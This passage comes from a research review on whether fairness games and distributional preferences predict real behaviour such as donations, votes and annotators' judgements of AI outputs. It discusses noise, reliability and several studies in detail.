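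The Swiss finding on beliefs about success has a similar problem. Inequality-averse and altruistic people supported redistribution less if they thought that effort matters for success, whereas among selfish people this belief made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that only people who care about others act on such beliefs. This is plausible, but the estimate for selfish people is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among the inequality-averse.

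The comparison between proposals is more convincing. Inequality-averse people were clearly more likely than selfish people to support the two proposals aimed at high incomes, the tax and the salary cap. The effect for altruists was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between altruists and inequality-averse people was significant. These two types did not differ significantly in their support for the minimum wage and the basic income, which most people saw as helping the poor. This agrees with the Danish evidence that a dislike of having less than others matters most when a policy makes the people at the top worse off.

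The researchers also asked about a proposal to choose federal judges by lot, to check that the tasks were not just measuring interest in politics. People's types did not predict their answers.

Stating support for a proposal in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so Fehr and colleagues compared stated support with votes and donations. Average support by canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state, correlated at 0.61 with the actual votes. Two years later, 573 of the participants each received 20 francs and could donate any of it to political and civic groups. Support for redistribution in 2017 correlated at 0.28 with donations to groups that favoured it. The four questions about politics predicted these donations considerably better than the 14 paid tasks predicted answers to the four questions in the same survey.

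In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) studied self-reported votes in the United States. They recruited 1,002 members of the American Life Panel, an internet survey of adults, and had them play dictator games in which the price of giving varied. The design separates how much people care about others from what they want for others.

Fisman and colleagues call people equality-focused if they spend more on another person as the price of giving rises, and efficiency-focused if they spend less. Suppose someone has 90 dollars to divide. If passing on a dollar costs two dollars, a person who wants equal payoffs spends 60 dollars, and both end up with 30. If it costs 50 cents, the same person spends 30 dollars, and both end up with 60. A person who wants the largest total spends nothing at the higher price and all 90 dollars at the lower one. A selfish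 person spends nothing at either price. By this measure, 58 percent of the participants were equality-focused, but only two people out of 1,002 consistently maximised the total.

Equality-focused people were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and to identify as Democrats, after controlling for demographics and state of residence. The weight people put on their own payoff relative to the other person's had no significant relationship with either. A score based only on how much each person gave away would therefore have missed the preference that was related to politics. Fisman and colleagues also cite their earlier research on Yale Law School students, in which efficiency-focused students were more likely to go into corporate law and equality-focused students were more likely to work for non-profit organisations.

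The American games, however, could not measure aversion to disadvantageous inequality, because giving always helped the other person and nobody could pay to reduce someone else's payoff. In the Danish and Swiss data, that aversion was at least as closely related to political views as willingness to help was.

### Students and everyone else

Most laboratory experiments use students, whose preferences may differ from those of the general population. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) compared the 815 Swiss adults with 65 students at two universities in Zurich, using 12 allocation tasks. About half the adults were inequality-averse, but no such type appeared among the students. Around 55 percent of the students were selfish, compared with 15 percent of the adults, and most of the other students were altruists. If the students had resembled the adults, 20 to 30 of them should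 have mostly chosen equal payoffs even when this made both people poorer, but only one did.

Age explains much of the difference. Among the adults, those aged 65 and over had an average α about three times that of the 18- to 25-year-olds, and their β was about 40 percent higher. University graduates had a lower α than people who had completed only compulsory schooling, while income made no clear difference. Students still scored lower on both weights than other people their age.

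Sixty-five students are enough to show that a gap this large exists, but too few to measure it precisely. The students also came from a pool of people who sign up for experiments, whereas a market research company recruited the adults, so the groups differed in more than student status. The size of the estimated weights is less trustworthy than the difference in how the two groups chose, because the average β among the young non-students was just above 1, a level Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible, and about three times the average in the meta-analysis of fairness weights.

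The use of students might explain why aversion to disadvantageous inequality, as measured in the London games, predicted donations so poorly. If nearly all students have an α close to zero, there is little variation for the games to measure. But the students in Zurich were divided fairly evenly between people who would pay to help someone worse off and people who would not. A dictator game measures that difference, so a lack of variation probably doesn't explain London's near-zero correlation between dictator gifts and donations.

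### Who took part, and what causes what

More than three-quarters of the Danes invited did not take part, and those who did had somewhat more education and higher incomes. Reweighting the sample to match the population changed the results little, but it can correct only for characteristics in the records, and nobody has measured the inequality aversion of the people who did not take part. In the American study, about 59 percent of the people invited completed the experiment, but the researchers had invited members of an existing survey panel.

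Selection of this kind can weaken a correlation as well as exaggerate it. Suppose some people take part because they like to help, and these people also tend to donate, while others take part because inequality interests them. Participants who do not donate will then be unusually likely to care about inequality, so the correlation will be lower among participants than in the population. It is impossible to tell whether the Danish figures are too high or too low without knowing why people agreed to take part.

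None of these studies can show that a preference for equality causes donations or votes. The Danish results barely changed when the researchers controlled for parents' education, income and wealth, which makes family background a less likely explanation. Religion or political conviction could still affect both how people divide money in an experiment and what they do outside it. The Swiss participants placed themselves on a left-right scale, but the main regressions leave this out, so it is unclear how much the allocation tasks would improve predictions based on that question alone.

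Politics may also change preferences. The American games took place in 2013, after Obama's voters had cast their ballots. Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023), in *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, measured preferences again three years later. Preferences in 2013 strongly predicted those in 2016, but people who voted for the Democratic candidate in both 2012 and 2016 had become more equality-oriented. They may have absorbed their party's outlook, or people already moving towards equality may have been more likely to stay with the Democrats. People whose household income rose became more self-interested.

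If the only aim is prediction, the direction of causation matters less, as long as the correlation holds among the people whose behaviour is being predicted. But it does affect which measure is worth collecting. If political conviction accounts for most of the link between allocation choices and views on redistribution, a few questions about politics would predict those views at least as well as 20 paid tasks, and would cost far less.

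## Experiments that make games predict field behaviour better

Fairness and generosity may be more closely related than a weak correlation between a game and a donation suggests. Someone may misread one row of an allocation task or turn a collector away on a bad day, and a researcher who records each choice only once can't tell such accidents from a stable disposition. Researchers have tried to raise the correlation by averaging repeated choices and by making the game more like the behaviour it should predict.

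### How noise hides a correlation

Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people and not noise. If the noise in the game is unrelated to the noise in the field measure, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.40, the game has a reliability of 0.6 and a single act in the field has a reliability of 0.2 (both reliabilities are illustrative). The observed correlation would then be 0.40 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.14, which equals the average in the meta-analysis of lab-field studies. That average is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link measured with a lot of noise. It is equally compatible with a true correlation of 0.14 measured without noise, and we can't tell which is right unless somebody has measured the reliabilities.

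Adding up many acts helps because stable differences between people accumulate while noise partly cancels. Suppose one act has a variance of 1, with 0.2 from stable differences and 0.8 from noise. Over ten acts, each person's stable part becomes ten times as large, so its variance grows a hundredfold, to 20. The noise variance grows only tenfold, to 8. The total therefore has a reliability of 20/28, or 0.71, and its correlation with the game rises to 0.26. Repeating the game helps in the same way.

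| Field acts added up | Reliability of the total | Correlation with one round of the game | Correlation with seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

In this example, playing the game seven times barely raises the correlation if the researcher observes only one act in the field, because most of the noise is in the field measure. Combining more observations cannot raise the correlation above its true value of 0.40, and if the true value were zero, every entry in the last two columns would be zero too.

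Wang and Navarro-Martinez trace the idea to the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who argued in 1979 that broad personality traits predict single acts badly but totals of many acts much better.

### Two weeks of everyday helping

The same pair of researchers tested this on economic games in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023). They tracked people's helpful behaviour for 14 days with the day reconstruction method, in which participants look back on a day and report what they did. The participants also played three games on seven occasions.

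Each game correlated weakly with any single helpful act. The correlation rose substantially as Wang and Navarro-Martinez added up more acts and more rounds, and it rose further when they used statistical methods that account for measurement error. They conclude that the games capture dispositions that matter in daily life, and that researchers can use them to predict how helpful a person is overall.

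This is the best evidence that noise partly explains the weak correlations in earlier studies. It also fits the somewhat better results from fishing nets and other measures that reflect many days of behaviour. But averaging removes only random error. People who like to think of themselves as generous may give more in every round and also report more helping every evening, and adding up their reports would strengthen that pattern instead of cancelling it. Tax records, as in Denmark, avoid this problem but cover only one kind of helping.

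The statistical methods are also less useful than adding up for predicting a person's behaviour. They usually estimate how strongly the underlying dispositions are related, or what the correlation would be if both measures were perfect. Those estimates help test whether the theory is right, but anyone predicting a person's behaviour has only that person's actual, noisy score.

Haesevoets and colleagues also added up many decisions. Their participants played repeated trials of three cooperation games with varying payoffs, and reported their donations, commuting and environmental habits. Wang and Navarro-Martinez cite this work to support the view that more rounds or more games are likely to improve prediction.

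### Making the game resemble the request

In their other 2023 study, Wang and Navarro-Martinez kept to single decisions and changed the game instead. They recruited 440 people, mainly current and former students of a university in Barcelona. On the first day, most participants played one or two of four versions of the dictator game, each with about €5 at stake. In the standard version, they divided the money with another participant. In the charity version, they divided it with a medical charity. In the earned-money version, they first earned the €5 by typing 17 sequences of characters on a computer, then decided how much to give to the charity. In the face-to-face version, they earned the money, received it in coins and met a woman with a donation bucket at the laboratory door.

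A few days later, everyone came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in a mix of notes and coins, so they could donate almost any amount. Participants left about three minutes apart and crossed a square, where a research assistant asked each of them to give to a different charity. About half gave nothing. Some weeks later, they received an email, apparently unconnected with the experiment, about volunteering for charities. The researchers scored each person's interest from 0, for not clicking the link, to 4, for looking closely at several projects or visiting a charity's own site.

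| Version | People who completed both sessions | Average gift in the game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 102 | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity | the same 102 | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earned money | 101 | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Face to face | 98 | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The face-to-face game accounts for 43 percent of the variation in donations in the square, about ten times as much as the standard game. Its correlation with donations is 0.65, so a researcher who used it to guess which of two people would give more would be right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent using the standard game.

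Replacing the other participant with a charity did not improve prediction, even though the recipient in the square was also a charity. People gave generously to the charity when the researchers had just handed them the money, and even those who later gave the collector in the square nothing had given an average of €1.96 out of €5. Prediction improved when participants had to earn the money, which agrees with earlier evidence that people treat earned money differently from a windfall. The face-to-face request raised the correlation by only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

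The standard and charity versions had the same players, but the other two had separate samples, so comparisons involving those two also compare different groups of people. This matters less than it might, because the jump from 0.18 to 0.58 is too large to attribute to chance and donations in the square were similar in every group. With about 100 people per version, the true correlation for the face-to-face game could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.75. The design also doesn't show the effect of earning the money in a game with an ordinary recipient, because the researchers added the changes in a fixed order.

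They also gave all participants questionnaires on empathy and on the Big Five, the five broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure. No single score had a correlation above 0.13 with donations, and all nine scores together accounted for 7 percent of the variation in donations. The standard dictator game predicted donations about as well as one of these questionnaires, which suggests that weak prediction is not limited to economists' measures.

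### General trait or rehearsal

The collectors at the laboratory door and in the square were both women with a bucket, and they used the same sentence apart from the name of the charity. Both met people who had just received wages in cash. These similarities leave open whether the face-to-face version still measures a general trait or whether participants only rehearsed the act that the researchers wanted to predict.

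If this version measured general helpfulness more accurately than the standard game, it should also have predicted interest in volunteering better. Neither it nor the earned-money version did. The samples are too small to show that these versions did worse than the standard game, but there is no sign that they did better.

The two field behaviours were also almost unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people and a margin of error of about ±0.10. If one trait correlated at 0.4 with each behaviour, and the behaviours had nothing else in common, they would correlate at 0.16 with each other, which is outside that margin. A trait that correlated at 0.3 with each would produce a correlation of only 0.09, which the data can't rule out. The volunteering score was probably also noisy, since more than 60 percent of people scored zero and some of them may never have read the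 email.

The figures from the square help to separate noise from context. In the attenuation formula, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A correlation of 0.65 therefore requires each measure to have a reliability of at least 0.65², or 0.42, which means people who give to one collector tend to give to the next. If the standard game has a reliability of 0.6, as in the earlier example, its correlation with donations in the square, corrected for noise, is at most 0.21/√(0.6 × 0.42), or about 0.42. Even after this generous correction, the standard game and the collector's request seem to draw on largely different motives.

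This also complicates the case for adding up helpful acts. A donation can be a reliable measure of how someone responds to collectors but a poor measure of general helpfulness, because anything specific to collectors is noise when measuring general helpfulness. The example above assumed that any two helpful acts correlate at 0.2. If the typical correlation were 0.02, a researcher would need more than 120 acts, instead of ten, to reach a reliability of 0.71.

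The 0.65 should also be treated with caution because people who had given to the first collector may have given to the second partly to be consistent, and people who had refused once may have found it easier to refuse again. Wang and Navarro-Martinez checked for carry-over by including 102 people who played no games on the first day, and these people gave similar amounts in the square. This rules out a large effect on the average donation, but not a tendency to repeat oneself, which would raise some donations, lower others and increase the correlation. A few people may have done the opposite, since four told the collector that they had just given to the first charity. The main analysis leaves these four out, and including them made no important difference.

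The face-to-face game is useful for predicting donations to a collector, but it gives little reason to expect the same people to help in other ways. Wang and Navarro-Martinez accept this limit. They recommend adding context when a researcher wants to predict a particular behaviour, and using the plain games, with many rounds, to measure general tendencies and test theories that do not mention context. Researchers studying how people judge AI outputs would also need to decide whether they want to predict a particular judgement or measure a general tendency before choosing a game.

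### Whether people keep their preferences

A fairness weight can predict later behaviour only if the preference lasts. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, examined this with 1,731 people in Switzerland, of whom 467 took part in both 2017 and 2020, 348 only in 2017, and 916 only in 2020. Everyone completed 12 paid allocation tasks with seven options each, including some in which they could pay to reduce the other person's payoff.

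The researchers sorted people into groups with an algorithm that makes no assumptions about what they want. It treats each person's 12 choices as a point in a 12-dimensional space and starts with one group centred on the average. Anyone too far from every centre becomes the centre of a new group, and everybody else joins the nearest one. The algorithm then recalculates the centres and repeats these steps until nobody changes group. The researchers set the distance that counts as too far, and the number of groups follows from it.

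With three groups, the same types appeared in all four data sets, counting the two rounds of the repeat participants separately.

| Type | Repeat participants, 2017 | Repeat participants, 2020 | 2017 only | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 48% | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 42% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Predominantly selfish | 10% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

Allowing a fourth group added little. In three of the data sets it contained fewer than 2 percent of the people, and in the other it split the inequality-averse group in two. Allowing only two groups put people who wanted different things, such as the selfish and the inequality-averse, in the same group.

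The evidence for three types among Swiss adults is therefore good, although two of the four data sets come from the same 467 people. The types may not exist everywhere, since the inequality-averse type was missing among the Zurich students, and most participants in Barcelona were also students.

The share of each type can stay stable even when individuals change type. If every repeat participant had drawn a new type at random in 2020, in the proportions observed that year, the table would look the same and about 40 percent would have kept their type by chance. The number of selfish repeat participants grew from 46 to about 75, so at least 29 people must have changed type. The three-year persistence that Fisman and colleagues found in the United States is better evidence about individuals.

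Fehr and colleagues also used the types to predict choices in further allocation tasks. They predicted the exact choice among seven options 67 to 73 percent of the time using only a person's type and the typical weights for that type, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. Predictions using weights estimated separately for each person were no more accurate, at 68 to 70 percent. A machine learning method that fitted the original choices almost perfectly was right only 28 to 33 percent of the time on the new tasks, because it did not model how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's.

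Types predicted choices about as well as individual weights did, which is a little discouraging for anyone who wants to rank people. It suggests that much of the difference between two people of the same type is either noise or too small to matter, so a long battery of tasks may reveal little more than which of the three types a person belongs to. The predictions were also for more choices of the same sort, so they show that the formula describes allocation tasks well, but not whether it describes anything else.

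### From one game to another

In 2011, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran the test that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed, predicting people's play in two games from weights estimated in two others. According to *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time* (Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2019), the weights predicted the behaviour of the whole group considerably better than that of individuals. Other attempts gave mixed results, though one team found that cooperative behaviour was correlated across five games spread over 124 days.

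Hedegaard and colleagues tried again with a large sample of the Danish population, recruited with the national statistics agency's help. In each of 14 tasks, 885 people chose between 50 kroner each for themselves and another person and an unequal split, which left them ahead in some tasks and behind in others. About a quarter gave contradictory answers, which left 650 for the main analysis. The same people had played a public goods game more than a year earlier, and they played a trust game in the same round of experiments as the 14 tasks.

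In this trust game, if the first player trusts the second, the second can keep 90 kroner and leave the first with 20, or take 40 and leave the first with 80. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, betraying the first player gives a utility of 90 − 70β and honouring their trust gives 40 − 40α, so a person should honour it only if 7β − 4α is greater than 5. Someone who doesn't mind being behind, with α equal to 0, needs a β above 0.71. Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β keep 7β − 4α below 3, which means nobody should honour trust here. Any researcher using the formula to explain why some people do would have to drop those limits, as Hedegaard and colleagues did.

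The formula, using each person's own weights, predicted 73 percent of the second players' choices correctly. The results imply that only about a quarter of players honoured trust, so predicting betrayal for everyone would have been right about as often. The weights were still somewhat informative, since players predicted to honour trust were 23 percentage points more likely to do so than the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was about 0.16.

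In the public goods game, the formula predicts that people with a β above 0.5 will match what they expect others to contribute, as long as they don't enjoy being behind, and that those with lower values will contribute nothing. Predictions based on the weights and each player's stated expectations correlated at about 0.25 with actual contributions. People who would pay to help someone worse off contributed more, even after the researchers controlled for expectations. But the players the researchers classified as selfish contributed an average of 32 kroner out of 50, compared with 39 for altruists, although a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

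Players' contributions were far more closely related to what they expected others to contribute than to their weights. Adding expectations raised the share of variation explained from 4 to 60 percent. However, some players may have assumed that others were like themselves, in which case their contributions would explain their expectations rather than the reverse.

Of 22 predictors, including age, income, IQ and personality, the allocation choices were the best single predictor of behaviour in each game. However, all 22 together accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the trust game and 14 percent in the public goods game. More than a year separated the allocation tasks from the public goods game, so the finding supports some stability over time.

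Consistency across these games is still a weaker test than predicting behaviour in the field. In all of the games, people divided a researcher's money with strangers on the same website and knew they were taking part in a study. Someone who is generous whenever researchers are watching would look consistent across them all but might act quite differently in a shop or an office.

Even whether behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another depended on how the researchers measured preferences. Some of the Danes had also divided 150 kroner in an ordinary dictator game, in a different round from the other tasks. The amount they kept was not significantly related to their behaviour in the trust game or the public goods game, or even to their choices in the 14 allocation tasks. In London, the amount people gave in the dictator game did predict their behaviour in other games, but part of that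 consistency may have come from playing them all within about an hour.

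## Studies of what predicts an annotator's judgement

Researchers who study annotators have mostly collected judgements first and then looked for annotator characteristics that correlate with them, whereas economists usually measure a person's fairness weight first and then look for behaviour it might predict. The annotator studies started with age, schooling and politics, which are easy to ask about, and later added attitudes, values and personality. Few of them measure social preferences, and the closest any comes to measuring a fairness weight is a two-question altruism scale.

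### Equal treatment and equal payoffs

In their study of comment moderation, Lerner and colleagues asked annotators directly what would be unfair, which makes the study a natural benchmark. They selected pairs of comments on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, then compared groups by their odds of accepting that a moderator could treat the two comments in a pair differently.

| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio for accepting different treatment |
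|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| High school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |

A ratio below 1 means the group was more likely than its comparison group to want equal treatment. Older annotators therefore favoured equal treatment more than younger ones did. The paper's text states this age result backwards, although it describes the education figures correctly. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to annotators' own opinions.

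These effects are small. If graduates accepted different treatment in half of their answers, the odds ratios would imply 44 percent for people with a high school diploma and 36 percent for those without one. With two groups of equal size, the gap between 50 and 44 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between schooling and a single judgement. Adding up all 20 of a person's judgements would raise the correlation, just as adding up helpful acts does.

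Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers on annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, using one group's guesses at a time. The classifiers did not generally do best on the group they were trained on. For example, one trained on younger annotators predicted older annotators' guesses with 63 percent accuracy, while one trained on older annotators reached 59 percent on the same task. Chance accuracy was 50 percent.

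Fairness in this study means that a moderator should treat similar comments alike, whichever group they mention. A fairness weight measures how much someone dislikes gaps in payoffs, and a person who dislikes them could answer the moderation question either way. Suppose one comment mocks Muslims and another mocks Christians in the same words. One annotator may want the moderator to delete both or neither. Another may think the comment about Muslims does more harm, because Muslims already face more hostility, and want only that one deleted. The second annotator could easily be the one who gives more to a poorer stranger.

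In the comparison of Swiss adults with students, older and less educated adults put more weight on inequality, and in Lerner and colleagues' data, older and less educated annotators were keener on equal treatment. This parallel is suggestive but hardly evidence that the two are linked, because two characteristics that each vary slightly with age and schooling can easily be unrelated to each other.

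### What demographics add for a new annotator

A group difference is useful for prediction only if it improves predictions for people whose judgements the developer hasn't seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets with 2,614 annotators. The tasks were rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the sentiment of tweets and the safety of conversations with a chatbot. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's rating either from the text alone or from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education.

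Demographics improved the predictions slightly when the same annotators appeared in the training and test data. Giving the model an identification number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number did not substantially improve them further. For annotators absent from the training data, demographics made a negligible improvement in all five tasks.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the apparent improvement from using demographics came from annotators with a combination of characteristics that no other annotator shared. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about women or graduates. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for annotators with common combinations.

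Personal characteristics may fit the judgements a study has already collected only because they identify individual annotators. A long personality questionnaire would identify people even more precisely than four demographic questions do. A fairness weight could also identify them, so researchers should test it on new annotators.

### Altruism, empathy and attitudes to race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their demographics. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes. For the altruism scale, they rated how important social justice (including care for the weak) and equality of opportunity were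 as principles in their lives.

The table shows how some of these measures correlated with a person's average rating of the five anti-Black posts.

| Measure | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The correlations for altruism are much higher than the average correlation of 0.14 between games and field behaviour. However, endorsing the two principles requires no sacrifice, and both are political. Altruism correlated at −0.52 with conservatism and at −0.64 with racist beliefs, so it may have predicted the ratings mainly because liberals scored high on it.

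The published correlations imply that altruism and ratings of racism would correlate at about 0.28 among people with the same politics, and at about 0.12 among people with the same level of racist beliefs. The correlation for empathy drops less when politics is held constant, from 0.29 to about 0.26, because empathy is only weakly related to party leaning. Altruism and empathy thus help predict the ratings beyond what politics predicts, but answers to a direct question about race account for most of the correlation between altruism and the ratings.

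The design probably made all these correlations larger than they would be among ordinary annotators. Sap and colleagues included only Black participants, white liberals and white conservatives, which widened the range of opinions. The participants answered the attitude questions just after rating the posts, so some may have tried to make their answers match their ratings. Averaging over five posts also removed some of the noise in single ratings.

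In a second study, 173 people each rated about 18 of 571 posts and answered one question about each attitude. Neither altruism nor empathy significantly predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts, although racist beliefs still did. A single question is a noisy measure, and each person rated only about four anti-Black posts, so the study could have missed a modest link. But this study is closer to real annotation than the first, and a developer would face the same noise.

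Altruism also did not predict ratings of posts in African American English or posts with swearwords, even in the first study. People who value equality objected to posts that attacked a disadvantaged group, but they were not harsher judges in general. This suggests that a fairness weight, too, might matter only when the outputs differ in how they treat people.

### Attitudes to AI

Annotators increasingly check labels that a machine has suggested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed an apparently unrelated survey on their attitudes to AI and automation.

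People sceptical of AI corrected the suggestions more often. They sometimes changed correct figures, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no clear difference, so the less accurate annotators were probably not just saving effort.

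The week's delay makes this better evidence than a study that measures attitudes straight after the judgements. However, the task had correct answers, whereas annotators who compare two acceptable outputs have to rely on their own preferences. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predict judgements about AI, and Sap and colleagues found the same for race. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a general disposition would also predict judgements.

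### Choices between models' responses

The studies closest to ordinary preference annotation use the PRISM dataset. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 of its participants. Before using any of the models, participants rated the importance of qualities in an AI's responses, such as being factual, safe, creative and helpful. Each participant then held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. Participants rated every response from 1 to 100.

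Chen and colleagues first used a pooled model to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher, without any information about that person. It was right 65.8 percent of the time. They then added different kinds of personal information and tested the predictions on held-out conversations.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
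| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, combined with how others perceived each model | +0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with features of the text | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better statistical method, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the written feedback improved predictions by a statistically significant amount, and with a dozen comparisons even that gain may be chance. Demographics made the predictions worse, presumably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for new people. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on PRISM without information about individual raters reached a similar 64 percent accuracy on people it had not seen. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later and trained models on each person's own preferences. According to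 Chen and colleagues, this was only marginally better than training on everyone's preferences together.

People differed in what they rewarded. On average, they preferred longer responses, but the strength of this preference varied widely. If it follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven preferred shorter responses. Six conversations per person were too few to tell who they were. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at about 0.02. Their simulations showed that, with so little data, real differences of this size would produce correlations almost as low.

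A short game could help here if it measured a relevant preference more precisely than a handful of ratings can. But a general question may miss what drives the ratings. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, while their relative priorities among the seven general qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. Similarly, in the donation experiment in Barcelona, a specific request predicted behaviour much better than a general game did.

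People who said they cared more about one quality than about other qualities gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants thought were strong on that quality. But this relationship was too weak to improve predictions of which response a person would rate higher.

### Personal values and personality

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure, a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The questionnaire covers concern for others as well as achievement, security and independence. The 121 participants read eight everyday dilemmas, four of which set concern for others against personal achievement. For each dilemma, they saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the adviser they would want to ask.

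Suppose someone values kindness above achievement and has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser recommends the party because going shows care for the friend. A second also recommends the party, but because going is good for one's reputation. A third recommends staying home, saying a good friend shouldn't overextend themselves.

Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the other option, 40 percent of the time. They chose the first kind 31 percent of the time and the second 29 percent. The first two kinds, which recommended the option favoured by the person's values, together received 60 percent of the choices, compared with 67 percent expected from random picking. When two advisers recommended that option, whether their reasons matched the person's values made no detectable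 difference.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative while respecting what they care about. That is plausible, but people may also just find an argument for an unexpected conclusion more interesting to read. The study had no fourth adviser that recommended the unexpected option for reasons foreign to the person's values, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The preference for the third adviser also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. Even an accurate measure of someone's values may therefore fail to predict which output they prefer, because their preference depends on what they want the output for.

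Evidence on personality is more limited. *Personality Matters* (2025) reports that people of different personality types disagreed about how helpful GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were. It compared only these two models, and differences between types do not show how well personality would predict a new person's choices. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), researchers had language models simulate learners' ratings of feedback on their work. Including the learners' Big Five traits generally brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones but did not consistently improve the ranking of different pieces of feedback.

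### What disappears when annotators compare

A measure can predict annotators' scores without predicting their rankings. A harsh rater may give two outputs 20 and 30 while a lenient one gives them 70 and 80. Anything that predicts leniency will predict these scores, but both raters prefer the second output. Chen and colleagues found that in PRISM, estimates of each person's preferences improved predictions of scores but not of rankings.

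*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much of the variation in ratings can be irrelevant to comparisons between models. Three annotators rated the emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences. Of the variance from random factors, 29 percent came from differences in the annotators' overall leniency, 7 percent from differences between sentences, and 23 percent from annotators being more or less lenient about particular sentences, whichever model had produced the emojis. All three components cancel out when an annotator compares two models' emojis for the same sentence. The percentages are imprecise because there were only three annotators, but annotators clearly look more different in their ratings than they would in their comparisons.

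The same caution applies to *iNews* (2025), a study of how strongly people react to news. The content of the news accounted for 13 percent of the variation in the ratings, and adding personal characteristics raised this to 29 percent. The increase may partly reflect that some people react more strongly than others to news in general, which would not help to predict which of two stories a person reacts to more strongly.

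Much of what remains after the cancelling may be inconsistency. In the emoji study, another 33 percent of the variance was residual. This residual combines annotators' tastes for particular outputs with differences that would appear if the same person rated the same output twice. Researchers can separate the two only by asking people the same question more than once.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences before modelling disagreement between people. They say some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot, which may change with the wording or the order of the options. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset on harmful content, the majority verdict changed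 for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing annotators for any reason would flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. But average ratings also shifted by 13 points out of 100, which suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction.

Annotators' inconsistency limits how well any measure can predict their choices. If an annotator prefers one output to another but would pick it only three times out of four, two separate answers from this person would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and someone who knew the preference perfectly could predict a single answer only 75 percent of the time. If most PRISM participants were this inconsistent, the pooled model's 65.8 percent would already be close to the limit. If they nearly always repeated their choices, there would be much more left for personal characteristics to explain.

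Repeating a question does not reveal that annotators interpret a word differently if each interprets it the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Similarly, one annotator could take "fair" to mean identical treatment and another protection for the weaker group. They would disagree consistently even if they had the same fairness weights, and the developer would have to ask them what they thought the question meant.

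## Experiments in which people know their choices train an AI

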